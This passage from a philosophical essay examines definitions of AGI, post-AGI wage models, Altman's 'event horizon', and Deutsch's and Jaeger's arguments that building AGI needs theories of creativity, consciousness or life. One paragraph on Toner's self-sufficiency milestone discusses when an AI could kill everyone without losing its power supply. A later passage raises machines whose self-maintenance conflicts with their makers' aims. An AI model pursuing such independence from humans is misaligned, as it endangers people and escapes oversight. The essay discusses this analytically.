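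So labour's share of income approaches zero even though wages in this example don't fall. Restrepo also proves that total wages never drop below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. The result holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, its workers would have to compete for it with the owners of the machines. Individual workers can lose even if total wages don't fall. When software improvements set the pace of automation, wages for a skill drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that only people with that skill could do, because those people have no other task to move to.

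The two models therefore give opposite results for wages from almost the same definition of AGI. The likely reason is a difference in their explicit assumptions. People in Korinek and Suh's model already have capital to work with before AGI, whereas Restrepo compares the economy after AGI with one in which labour produces everything.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why full automation could raise or lower wages. Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of it, and full automation would raise output but lower labour's share. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would stay the same. If the share fell to 3 per cent, they would halve. They also distinguish automating all production from automating research. Automating all production would dramatically speed up growth even without automated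 research, but automating research alone might not.

Restrepo finds that automating science raises the growth rate without causing a singularity. If computing power grows exponentially, output also grows exponentially, but at a faster rate. The economy in his model therefore stays post-AGI forever, and its output never becomes infinite.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, because this makes rigorous discussion possible. His definition replaces a vague prophecy with a conditional claim, so critics can see which condition to dispute. For example, he assumes that enough computing power could make up for a machine's lack of a human touch, even in therapy. Someone who thinks patients will always want a person can reject that assumption and work out what follows. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) concludes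 from a survey of such models that post-AGI output is "radically assumption-sensitive", which is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a single forecast.

Forecasters can also leave AGI out altogether, so they don't have to decide whether it has arrived. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years from 2026 to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The State of AI reports that the model's user supplies guesses about how many tasks AI can affect, how many firms use it, how much time it saves and how often it replaces a person. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

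### Altman's horizon

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." No light can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so nobody outside can see past it. Altman still made predictions, which he should not have done if he meant Vinge's wall. He expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He also predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

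Fortune (2025) interpreted Altman's event horizon as the point where AI begins to improve itself. Altman describes researchers using AI to speed up AI research, but he calls this only a "larval version" of self-improvement because the systems don't rewrite their own code without human help. He may instead have meant a point of no return. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing its horizon, which fits his remark that life is less strange than one might expect.

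Later in the essay, Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve that always looks steep ahead and flat behind. But a curve that looks the same from every point has no particular point that marks a horizon, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that we have passed one. He could reply that the horizon moves with the observer, as it does at sea. Vinge (1998) accepted, in a message to Hanson's list, that people who became more than human would see a horizon where others saw a singularity. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that someone who went through it would remain the same person in any ordinary sense. Altman's gentle singularity is closer to the technological horizons that Vinge thought people had always been able to adapt to.

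Altman also describes 2025 as a time when we had "something close to AGI". In his account, we passed the event horizon before AGI, although many people expect AGI to cause the singularity. His dates for robots are more informative about what he is predicting than either term.

### Four milestones instead of one

Toner suggests four milestones that people could name when they predict a sudden change, each with its own expected consequence. The first is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who names this milestone can predict that AI will improve faster even though people have stopped contributing to the research. If progress slows instead, the forecast was wrong, regardless of what has happened to jobs.

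AI that is as adaptable as humans could cause massive job losses from which workers never recover. In the past, people who lost work to machines could often move to tasks that machines had not yet learned. Machines that learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people would take over those tasks too. A forecaster can therefore predict that new occupations will stop absorbing people who lose their old ones, which is more specific than predicting that wages will fall after AGI.

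Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy, chips or anything else. Altman imagines something similar when he describes robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and data centres. Toner argues that such systems *could* dispense with people, which doesn't imply that they would. The milestone matters for warnings of extinction because, until machines reach it, a system that killed everyone would soon lose its own power supply. That would give it a reason not to, if its plans required it to keep running. Self-sufficiency might come many years after software automates AI research, because it also requires robots that can do physical work such as maintaining a power grid.

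The remaining milestone is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Toner says reaching it should radically change how we interact with AI, but that is a claim about what people *ought* to do, and they might not do it. A forecaster can predict when most people will believe that machines are conscious, or when a court will first grant a machine a right, and we could check both predictions. To predict when machines will actually be conscious, the forecaster would need some idea of what makes anything conscious.

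## Must intelligence and consciousness be explained before intelligence can be built?

Nobody has an accepted theory of what makes something conscious or of how people come up with new ideas. If engineers need such a theory to build AGI, they may be much further from it than test results suggest.

People who connect these problems make different claims. A constitutive claim is that being intelligent includes being conscious, much as being a widow includes having been married, so a machine without experiences wouldn't be intelligent whatever it could do. A causal claim is that no machine could do certain tasks without having experiences. An explanatory claim is that engineers can't build a mind until somebody has explained how minds work. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, nobody thinks a heart needs feelings to pump blood, but the engineers who built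 the first artificial hearts had to know what a heart does.

Only the constitutive claim is about the meaning of "AGI". Someone who says that AGI cannot be built until we have a theory of the mind already understands the term well enough to say what is missing.

### Deutsch's argument

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has defended the explanatory claim since his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He restated it a year later in the essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, and developed it further in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

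Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can, by the known laws of physics, simulate any physical object as accurately as we like. Brains are physical objects, so some program would do everything a brain does. The philosopher John Searle objected that people have always compared the mind to the latest machinery, including steam engines and telegraphs, and that the computer is just another metaphor. Deutsch replies that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate any physical object, including neurons.

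This argument shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it. A program that prints next year's best-selling novel also exists, but knowing that doesn't help anyone write it. Deutsch thinks that finding the right program will take a theory of creativity, because he regards the ability to create new explanations as the essence of intelligence. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we learn by guessing and then criticising our guesses. For example, a child watching an adult make fire has to guess why the adult cuts a groove in wood and gathers dry kindling in order to know which movements to copy. Evidence can make us more or less confident in the guesses we already have, but Deutsch says that this updating never produces a new one.

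Programmers usually begin by specifying what a program should do. If it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, they can state the right output for every input. Deutsch contrasts this with a program for explaining dark matter, whose nature is unknown. Programmers who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them, so the program would add nothing new. He concludes that anyone who wants to create an AGI will have to give up the method of choosing a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

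Deutsch doesn't think we can recognise an AGI from its conversation alone either. In 2008 a program called Elbot won a prize for the most human-like chatbot. When a judge typed "spose", meaning "suppose", Elbot answered that robot marriages would last "till rust do us part". Deutsch guesses that the program mistook the word for "spouse" and retrieved a stock joke. If nobody had put the joke into the program, the same words could have been evidence of thinking. To tell the two cases apart, we need to explain whether the knowledge came from the programmer or the program.

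Deutsch expects the programming to be fairly easy once philosophers have explained creativity. He finds it plausible that we lack only a single idea, because humans are creative and other apes aren't, so the instructions for creativity must lie in the small genetic difference between us and chimpanzees. But a small difference can complete a large mechanism, as spark plugs do in a petrol car, and someone who understood only spark plugs couldn't build the car.

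He is more tentative about how creativity relates to consciousness. The two seem to have appeared together in humans, and he knows of no good argument that we could achieve them separately, so he assumes we can't.

Nat Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* include Deutsch's test for any claim to have explained consciousness: "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." In other words, anyone who understands consciousness can program it. Deutsch's argument about AGI depends on the converse, that nobody can program what they don't understand. The converse doesn't follow from the test, because people can sometimes make things they don't understand. They made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

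In support of the converse, Deutsch says that people very rarely find practical solutions to fundamental problems without an explanation of why they work. Anaesthesia is an exception, because doctors have used it to switch off consciousness since the 1840s and still have no agreed explanation of how it works.

### The code that outgrew bacteria

Deutsch thinks attempts to reproduce evolution on computers have run into a similar difficulty. In his view, evolution and thought both create knowledge. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that knowledge is information that tends to keep itself in existence once it has a physical form. For example, scientists publish successful theories rather than discard them, and organisms copy useful genes.

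Genes specify proteins in a code of three-letter words, and nearly every living thing uses the same code with small variations. The code at first evolved along with the organisms, but it stopped changing when they were still primitive single cells. For well over a billion years afterwards it specified nothing more complicated than bacteria, yet the same code was later used to specify wings, immune systems and the human brain.

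Deutsch suspects a "jump to universality", in which a small improvement suddenly gives a system a far greater range. Number systems made such a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits whose values depend on their position can express any whole number. But he doesn't know what the genetic code is universal for. It presumably can't specify every possible form of life, because it relies on particular chemicals such as proteins.

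Computer scientists have tried to use evolution without answering this question. Deutsch imagines a student who wants to make a robot walk. The student spends months designing its legs and writing routines for turning and avoiding obstacles, then has a computer randomly change the program and keep whichever version walks best. After thousands of rounds, the robot walks well. But the knowledge of how to walk may have come mainly from the student's routines. Deutsch observes that such programs always seem to stop improving once they can do the intended task, as we would expect if their programmers had supplied the knowledge.

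Deutsch proposes an experiment without the student. Researchers would take a walking robot already in use, replace its program with random numbers, and simulate as many rounds of mutation and selection as they liked. If the robot ever walked better than it originally did, he would accept that he was wrong. He doubts that it would, because a useful programming language would have to evolve along with the robot's skills, as the genetic code once did alongside organisms. *Creativity in Evolution*, a chapter on artificial life, also discusses what a "proto-DNA" would need to start an open-ended, creative process, but leaves several of the questions unanswered.

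Deutsch is drawing an analogy between evolution and creativity. In both cases, engineers are trying to reproduce something that nature achieved in a way we don't understand. He doesn't say that a full theory of evolution would give us a theory of creativity. His experiment is stricter than a test for AGI needs to be, because a machine could start with a lot of knowledge from its designers and still create more, just as children start with whatever their genes provide.

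### Minds that nobody designed

Natural selection produced human minds without any theory, and Deutsch doesn't deny that this could happen again. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he considers letting a population of ape-like programs evolve into AGIs in a virtual world. He objects that, if it succeeded, this would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering. So he can claim at most that people who set out to design a mind will need a theory, not that minds never arise without one.

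Deutsch's account of human origins makes even this less certain. Our ancestors hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years, so Deutsch infers that evolution favoured people who could preserve their culture by copying their elders, rather than people who could innovate. Copying complicated skills requires guessing what each action is for, so on his account the ability to create explanations spread because it made people good at imitation. Language models also begin by learning to imitate human writing, so creativity might arise from imitation again.

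Deutsch distinguishes this kind of imitation from "aping", in which animals use inborn tricks to copy simple behaviour without understanding it. He could say that language models ape human writing. But he argued in 2011 that a chatbot relying on stock replies would soon be recognisable as a machine. If each reply had an 80 per cent chance of seeming human, twenty in a row would have only about a 1 per cent chance. Today's models can talk sensibly for much longer than that on almost any subject, so they must be doing something better than choosing from stock replies, whether or not it amounts to understanding.

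### A proof that nobody had

A harder case for Deutsch to explain came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid with twenty rows, each quantity combines more than two quintillion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, since the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

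Nobody had a theory of creativity when the companies trained these models. Their engineers couldn't have put the proof in the program, as Elbot's programmer presumably did with the joke, because no human had a proof. The natural answer to Deutsch's question of who created the knowledge is that the models did, building on mathematics they had learned from people, just as human mathematicians build on other people's work.

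Deutsch could reply that a proof has a fixed, testable criterion of success. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. He similarly says that every improvement in chess engines since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from directing the search more narrowly towards a fixed goal. No program can check whether we have understood dark matter. An explanation has to do more than fit the data, because countless bad explanations would fit equally well.

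This is a real difference, but it weakens Deutsch's argument about specifications. Programmers can't list explanations nobody has thought of, but they may be able to recognise a good one. The rules of Lean don't contain a proof of VP ≠ VNP any more than the rules of chess contain a winning plan. Training towards a test can therefore lead to new knowledge, at least in mathematics. If Deutsch is right about explanations, a theory of creativity may still be necessary in subjects where we can't automate the test.

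Deutsch could also say that a thinker has to choose its own problems. At an event on 24 September 2025, reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also explain how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would convince him. He thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

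Solving a problem that mathematicians had posed decades earlier doesn't show that a model has motivations of its own. But we don't think less of a mathematician's intelligence because a supervisor suggested the problem. A model's account of why it chose a problem would also need checking. Language models have learned from many scientists' accounts of how they chose their problems, and a model could easily write a similar one that had little to do with what it actually did.

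Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. For Deutsch, a single genuine case is enough because he thinks anything able to create explanations can do so in any subject. But by accepting Altman's test, he has made it easier to refute his view that building an AGI requires a theory of creativity. That view would be wrong if GPT-8 passed the test before anyone had such a theory.

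Another possible reply is that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, as Deutsch argued in a talk summarised by Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*. He still distinguished genuine understanding from pattern matching in a September 2025 podcast, Sana's *David Deutsch*. The danger is that no achievement would ever count as progress in AGI. AI researchers have long complained that people call an ability intelligence only until somebody programs it. Deutsch dismisses the complaint as an excuse for failure, yet he proposed in 2011 that anything programmers could already do had nothing to do with general intelligence. He offered this only as a rule of thumb for the field at the time, but as a permanent rule it would make his view true by definition.

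It is also unclear how much explanation Deutsch requires. He doesn't expect the author of an AGI to explain every step behind a joke, just as evolutionary theory needn't explain every mutation. Developers already have a rough account of how some models learn to reason. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful methods more likely. Zarkadakis (2026), in *General Artificial Intelligence needs Consciousness*, describes how the model DeepSeek-R1 learned in this way to work step by step and check its own answers. This looks a little like Popper's guessing and criticism. If this rough account is enough, developers may already have much of the theory that Deutsch thinks they lack. If it isn't, he needs to say what is missing.

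A more modest version of his view is easier to defend. We may be able to build an AGI without explaining it, but need an explanation to know what we have built. Lean can verify a proof without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Knowing how the model works would help a great deal in judging whether it would do as well in a subject where nobody can check its answers.

### Is there a task that needs feelings?

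If some tasks can't be done without conscious experience, engineers have a practical reason to study consciousness. *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models* (Kyambadde, 2023) compares a hungry person who eats an apple with a robot that fetches one. The person feels hungry, sees the apple and remembers enjoying others. The robot's designers decided what it should want and what its internal symbols mean, so they deserve much of the credit for its success. Kyambadde argues that felt states help people recognise and solve problems for themselves.

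But people don't choose to feel hungry. That motive came from evolution, just as the robot's goal came from its designers. If people are more autonomous, it must be partly because of what they can do with their motives, such as ignoring hunger to finish a letter.

Kyambadde's solution doesn't require feelings either. According to the thesis, feelings give people's mental symbols a meaning that comes from the world rather than from a designer, and they help people control their own actions. Kyambadde wants engineers to reproduce these two functions and says they needn't explain experience first. If this works, a machine can be autonomous without feelings, as long as something in it performs both functions.

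Kyambadde also points out that feelings are prominent in every known example of general intelligence, so leaving out their role is risky. That is a reason to study what feelings do, but not strong evidence that a machine needs them, because machines can achieve the same result as animals by different means, as cars do by moving fast on wheels instead of legs.

Zarkadakis makes the bolder claim that conventional computers face limits that consciousness can overcome. One of these limits is the frame problem, which AI researchers discovered in the 1960s when they tried to describe actions in logic. If a robot moves a cup of tea, the tea moves too, but the colour of the wall stays the same. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts might need almost 100,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. Logicians later found concise ways to say that things stay the same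 unless something changes them. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a mind picks out the few facts that matter from the millions that don't.

People are good at this, but they do much of it unconsciously. Zarkadakis himself says we can predict whether the car in front will stop without being fully conscious of doing so. He suggests that consciousness takes over when something unexpected happens and a learned reaction isn't enough. Even if he is right about people, a machine might switch from routine to careful reasoning without feeling anything.

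The other limit he mentions is the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But there is no evidence that conscious people can do this either.

Zarkadakis argues separately that creativity depends on random processes that a computer can imitate but not reproduce. If true randomness were all a computer lacked, engineers could connect it to a physical source, such as radioactive decay. He also says that adding randomness to language models makes them invent more falsehoods, so the difficult part of creativity seems to be selecting the good ideas.

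As evidence that machines lack creativity, he cites a 2025 study of 57 AI agents. The agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of projects that ran from an idea through an experiment to a full report. A simpler explanation is that errors accumulate. If a project had thirteen steps and an agent succeeded at each one 70 per cent of the time, it would complete the project about 1 per cent of the time.

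Zarkadakis's ultimate test of AGI is a significant discovery made out of curiosity and a desire to do something worthwhile. If curiosity has to include a feeling, an unconscious machine fails automatically, even if it makes a better discovery than any human. The test then assumes the constitutive claim and provides no evidence for the causal one. The test researcher Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016, which requires only a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, is fairer, but an unconscious machine might pass it.

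Studies of people with brain damage come closer to testing the causal claim. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues examined a man who was blind in part of his visual field. He insisted that he saw nothing there, yet when asked to guess, he could point to objects and tell the direction of lines far better than chance. People with this condition, called blindsight, rarely use such information unless someone prompts them. This suggests that awareness is linked to acting on one's own initiative. But the damage may have destroyed the processes behind initiative along with the experience of seeing, so the loss of the experience may not explain the loss of initiative.

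The same difficulty would arise with machines. If an apparently unfeeling machine failed at a task, the reason might be a lack of memory or training rather than a lack of consciousness. If it succeeded, a defender of the causal claim could say that it must have been conscious. We could test the claim properly only if we could detect consciousness without relying on success at the task.

### Searle's "strong AI"

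Discussions of the constitutive claim often use the term "strong AI", which Searle introduced in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that a computer with the right program would literally understand things and have a mind. He used "weak AI" for the more cautious view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle argued against strong AI by imagining himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't. He answered that he could memorise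 the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, it allows the room to perform perfectly. Strong AI in Searle's sense concerns whether programs can produce minds, not how many tasks a machine can do. A robot might have a bee's feelings but be good only at finding flowers, and a machine might meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without understanding anything.

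Later writers have mixed up the two distinctions, perhaps because "strong" sounds like "capable". Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), note that people sometimes call AGI "strong AI". Zarkadakis treats "weak" as another word for "narrow". Kyambadde says that narrow AI is often called weak AI, and then describes weak AI as not designed to have the properties of a mind. A reader who confuses these meanings could easily think Searle's argument rules out AGI, when at most it shows that an AGI might not understand anything.

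Efimov and colleagues also make the constitutive claim, saying that "true" intelligence requires conscious thought and reflection on oneself, but they leave it out of their definition of AGI. That definition requires only that a robot learn, act and achieve its goals in verbal and non-verbal settings, both virtual and physical, without using unlimited resources. A robot could do all of that without meeting their condition for true intelligence.

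### If every function could be explained

In the mid-1990s Chalmers, who later made an argument about the singularity, coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why any physical or functional process is accompanied by experience. He contrasted it with questions about how the brain distinguishes objects, directs attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. These are hard too, but we know what an answer would look like, because we can explain a function by finding a mechanism that performs it. A complete account of toothache might explain why you wince, stop chewing and ring the dentist, and we could still ask why it hurts.

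The hard problem of consciousness suggests that AGI could be built without explaining experience, although people sometimes cite it as an obstacle. Finding proofs, making plans and learning a trade are all functions. If scientists could explain every function and still not have explained experience, engineers could in principle build all of those functions without solving the hard problem. We couldn't tell from their success whether the machine felt anything.

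Chalmers argues that a machine organised like a brain in all the relevant details would have the same experiences. He asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. He finds it implausible that the person's experiences could fade along the way while they went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. A law of nature may connect this kind of organisation to experience, in which case engineers could create consciousness without explaining it, just as people lit fires long before they understood what light was.

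One of Deutsch's own examples raises the same difficulty for his view. He imagines a biochemist who has never been able to see blue and is about to take a cure. She can predict that the sky and a blue card will look similar to her, and that she will call the new colour "blue". But no one, including her, can predict what blue will look like to her. If we can predict what she will say and do without knowing this, we might also be able to explain her creativity without explaining her experience, though Deutsch assumes that the two come together.

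Illusionists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that anything would be left over. They think the private, indescribable qualities we seem to find in our experiences don't exist. As Deutsch describes Dennett's version, looking inward means inspecting memories, some only a fraction of a second old, and evolution has made those memories false. On their view, we still need to explain why we are so sure we have these qualities, but that is another question about how the brain works.

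If illusionists are right, explaining consciousness is part of explaining the mind's functions, but it needn't be done before intelligence can be built. A machine might prove theorems and run an office without forming the false beliefs about itself that illusionists think we have about our own consciousness, unless such beliefs turn out to be useful. Deutsch objects that we could get rid of any awkward fact by denying it. He asks why this mistake seems so different from others, such as the belief that the Earth stands still. Illusionists accept that they must explain this. If they did, engineers could in principle build a machine that made the same mistake, and an illusionist would have little reason to think it less conscious than we are.

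Searle had a different reason for doubting that a simulated brain would be conscious. He pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Yet a simulated calculator really adds, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is still a proof. Deutsch's argument that computers can simulate anything therefore works well for intelligence, if intelligence means the ability to solve problems. It works for consciousness only if simulating experience produces real experience, as simulating addition produces real addition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this because he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

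## Is creating intelligence the same problem as explaining life?

Seth's doubt is about consciousness, but some biologists and philosophers think intelligence also depends on being alive. If they are right, building an AGI would require making a new kind of organism, not just writing better programs, and that might require working out what life is. Their argument starts from what the simplest organisms do to stay alive.

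### How a bacterium makes itself

A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to make fats, proteins and DNA. The fats form most of the membrane around the cell, which holds in the mixture of water, salts and other chemicals that proteins need to fold into working shapes. Some of these proteins make more fats and proteins, while others sit in the membrane, bringing in food and pumping out waste. Each part helps to produce or maintain the others, so if the membrane bursts, everything else soon stops working.

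In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts and boundary. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars but gets its walls and robots from elsewhere.

A candle flame is a harder case, since it keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns. The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a flame, a hurricane and an organism all last only while energy flows through them, but an organism also uses some of that energy to build structures that direct the flow, such as enzymes and membranes. These structures help to build one another.

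### Weak and strong continuity

Maturana and Varela also held that living is a process of cognition. Later philosophers developed this into life–mind continuity, the thesis that mind is an elaboration of the organising principles of life. *Life-mind continuity* (Oest, 2024) traces the standard definitions to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguished a weak version from a strong one in 1994. Weak continuity is the claim that everything with a mind is alive, although some living things have no mind. In the strong version, life and mind share a basic pattern of organisation, which is richer in minds.

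Strong continuity doesn't imply weak continuity, despite their names. As Oest argues, which things have minds is a separate question from what properties make up a mind. Suppose the shared pattern is keeping oneself stable by anticipating changes. A machine might do that without eating or growing. It would have something fundamental in common with living things, but whether it was alive would depend on what else life requires. Only weak continuity rules out minds in machines that aren't alive.

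Defenders of continuity also disagree about how simple a mind can be. Some think a bacterium that distinguishes food from poison has a minimal mind, while others think a mind requires a nervous system. Still others treat continuity mainly as a guide to research that they may revise in light of experiments.

### The argument from life

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argued that no algorithm could ever be a true AGI. Jaeger developed the argument a year later. It has five steps:

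1. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, or it dies.
2. Some things therefore matter to it. Sugar helps a bacterium to keep going, and a toxin harms it.
3. A situation is a problem only for someone to whom the outcome matters.
4. Nothing matters to an algorithm, because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing.
5. An algorithm therefore has no problems, and no intelligence, of its own.

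Jaeger supports the fourth step by pointing out that we can erase a program and reload it later without affecting how well it works. The contrast with organisms isn't perfect, since laboratories can freeze-dry bacteria and revive them years later. But unlike a running program, a bacterium in a warm dish has to work constantly to stay alive. Jaeger adds that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Even a language model that can discuss almost anything is doing the task its developers gave it, which is to find patterns in text and continue them.

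The second step is open to question. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a simple organism could evaluate its own condition. If the evaluation is another process inside the cell, something may have to evaluate that process too, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism is enough, it isn't clear why we should think the cell has a mind. Some philosophers who otherwise sympathise with Maturana and Varela accept that the simplest organisms are blind mechanisms.

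The behaviour of real bacteria fits this view quite well. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. Its receptors detect the shape of a molecule, and molecules of that shape have usually been worth swimming towards. A defender can answer that sugar is still good for the bacterium, whether or not anything in the cell registers that it is good. This is true, but it makes mattering a fact about what keeps the organism alive, and in that sense things matter to a tree as much as to a person. The third step seems to need more, because we don't usually say that a tree solves problems.

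People also care about many things that don't help them survive. A hunger striker's careful plan to win a political concession can be intelligent even though it puts the striker's life at risk. Jaeger mentions suicide as an exception to his rule that organisms aim to stay alive, and says that subverting the survival instinct takes considerable effort. But if people can have goals that conflict with survival, the need to survive can't be the only thing that makes a problem matter. At most, the capacity to care about anything may have first come from that need.

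### Competence or ownership?

The most important words in the argument, "of its own", could mean that a machine without a stake in anything can't perform certain tasks, or that it may perform every task but only on behalf of someone else.

Bruiger argues that unless an AI is an artificial organism, its intelligence really belongs to its creators, as with any tool. This is plausible for the AI's goals but less so for its abilities. A programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that beats the world champion. The goal of winning is the programmer's, but the skill can't be, because the programmer doesn't have it.

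Roli and colleagues also rely on the ownership of goals more than their conclusion suggests. They define general intelligence by a list of abilities that Herbert Roitblat published in 2020, which includes reasoning, learning and common sense, but also setting and adjusting one's own goals. If only organisms have goals of their own, then by this definition no algorithm is generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. Roli and colleagues accept that computers may acquire "quite impressive and general abilities" without being AGIs in their sense. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be highly autonomous, but a system could meet that condition by working unsupervised towards a goal that somebody gave it.

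They also make claims about competence. One concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism finds in its surroundings. A mug can be used to drink from, hold pencils, draw a circle or trap a spider. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that algorithms therefore can't discover new ones as organisms do. The first part is surely right, but a program doesn't need a complete list of possibilities to find one that nobody has mentioned. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, for example, yet programs write new ones all the time.

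Roli and colleagues also think that insight is beyond any algorithm. They describe a riddle in which the solver has to stop treating the digits as numbers and count the closed loops in their shapes, so 68 has a value of 3. They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. But if we can't observe the process that leads to an insight, we can't infer from the insight's suddenness whether the process was algorithmic.

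The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are stronger evidence, because AI models found them when no mathematician had. Jaeger had already accepted in 2023 that algorithms can outperform people at long, intricate proofs, since he regards these as well-defined problems. This answer is reasonable, but it makes mathematical discovery a poor example of what algorithms can't do.

Jaeger's broader claim about competence uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, the possible moves and the aim are fixed in advance. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and we first have to work out what the problem is. Jaeger thinks that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one, which consists of their code, their data and the computer they run on. *Naturalizing relevance realization* similarly argues that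 no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them.

Recent tests suggest that this difference matters less for performance than Jaeger expected. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, but GPT-6 Astra had to work out both the rules and the aim for itself. Freelance projects are closer to a large world because a client's instructions rarely mention everything that matters. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the lack of a stake might be one reason. But a stake can't be necessary for doing such work well, since the model completed some projects successfully without one.

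Jaeger's example of a bacterium also makes the claim about competence harder to defend. He says that even a bacterium can handle the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms for telling food from toxins. It got those mechanisms through natural selection, much as a model gets its mechanisms through training. If inherited mechanisms count as a solution for the bacterium, trained ones should count for the machine. A defender could say that the bacterium's mechanisms benefit the bacterium, while the model's benefit its users. That is true of most models, but it is again a difference in ownership rather than competence.

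This affects Jaeger's practical conclusion that an AGI running free against our wishes is extremely unlikely and that we should worry about misuse of narrow AI instead. A machine can do damage without goals of its own, just as a guided missile can destroy a target it has no stake in reaching. Bruiger sees a danger in machines that do have a stake, because a machine that maintained itself for its own sake might have aims that conflicted with those of its makers. People who want a useful tool therefore have a reason not to give it a stake in anything.

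### Seth and Thompson on feeling

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth connects consciousness with life but treats intelligence separately. He uses "intelligence" for what a system can do and "consciousness" for there being something it feels like to be that system. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

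Seth's case begins with the theory that brains constantly predict the signals they receive and correct their predictions when they are wrong. Many of these predictions are about the outside world, but others are about the body and serve mainly to control it. When you stand up, for example, your blood pressure has to rise briefly or you might faint. Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from predictions about the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas vision mostly presents us with objects in space.

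He then argues that regulating the body isn't a separate program running on top of our biology. Every neuron also has to keep itself alive, and some neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If staying alive and predicting are so closely mixed, copying the predicting alone may not produce consciousness.

This is a good explanation of why human feelings have the character they do, but it is weaker evidence that nothing else could have feelings. Someone can agree that our emotions make sense only given our need to regulate a body, and still think that a different system could be conscious in a different way. Seth himself finds it easier to defend the claim that we can understand human consciousness only by considering our nature as living things than the claim that consciousness depends on life.

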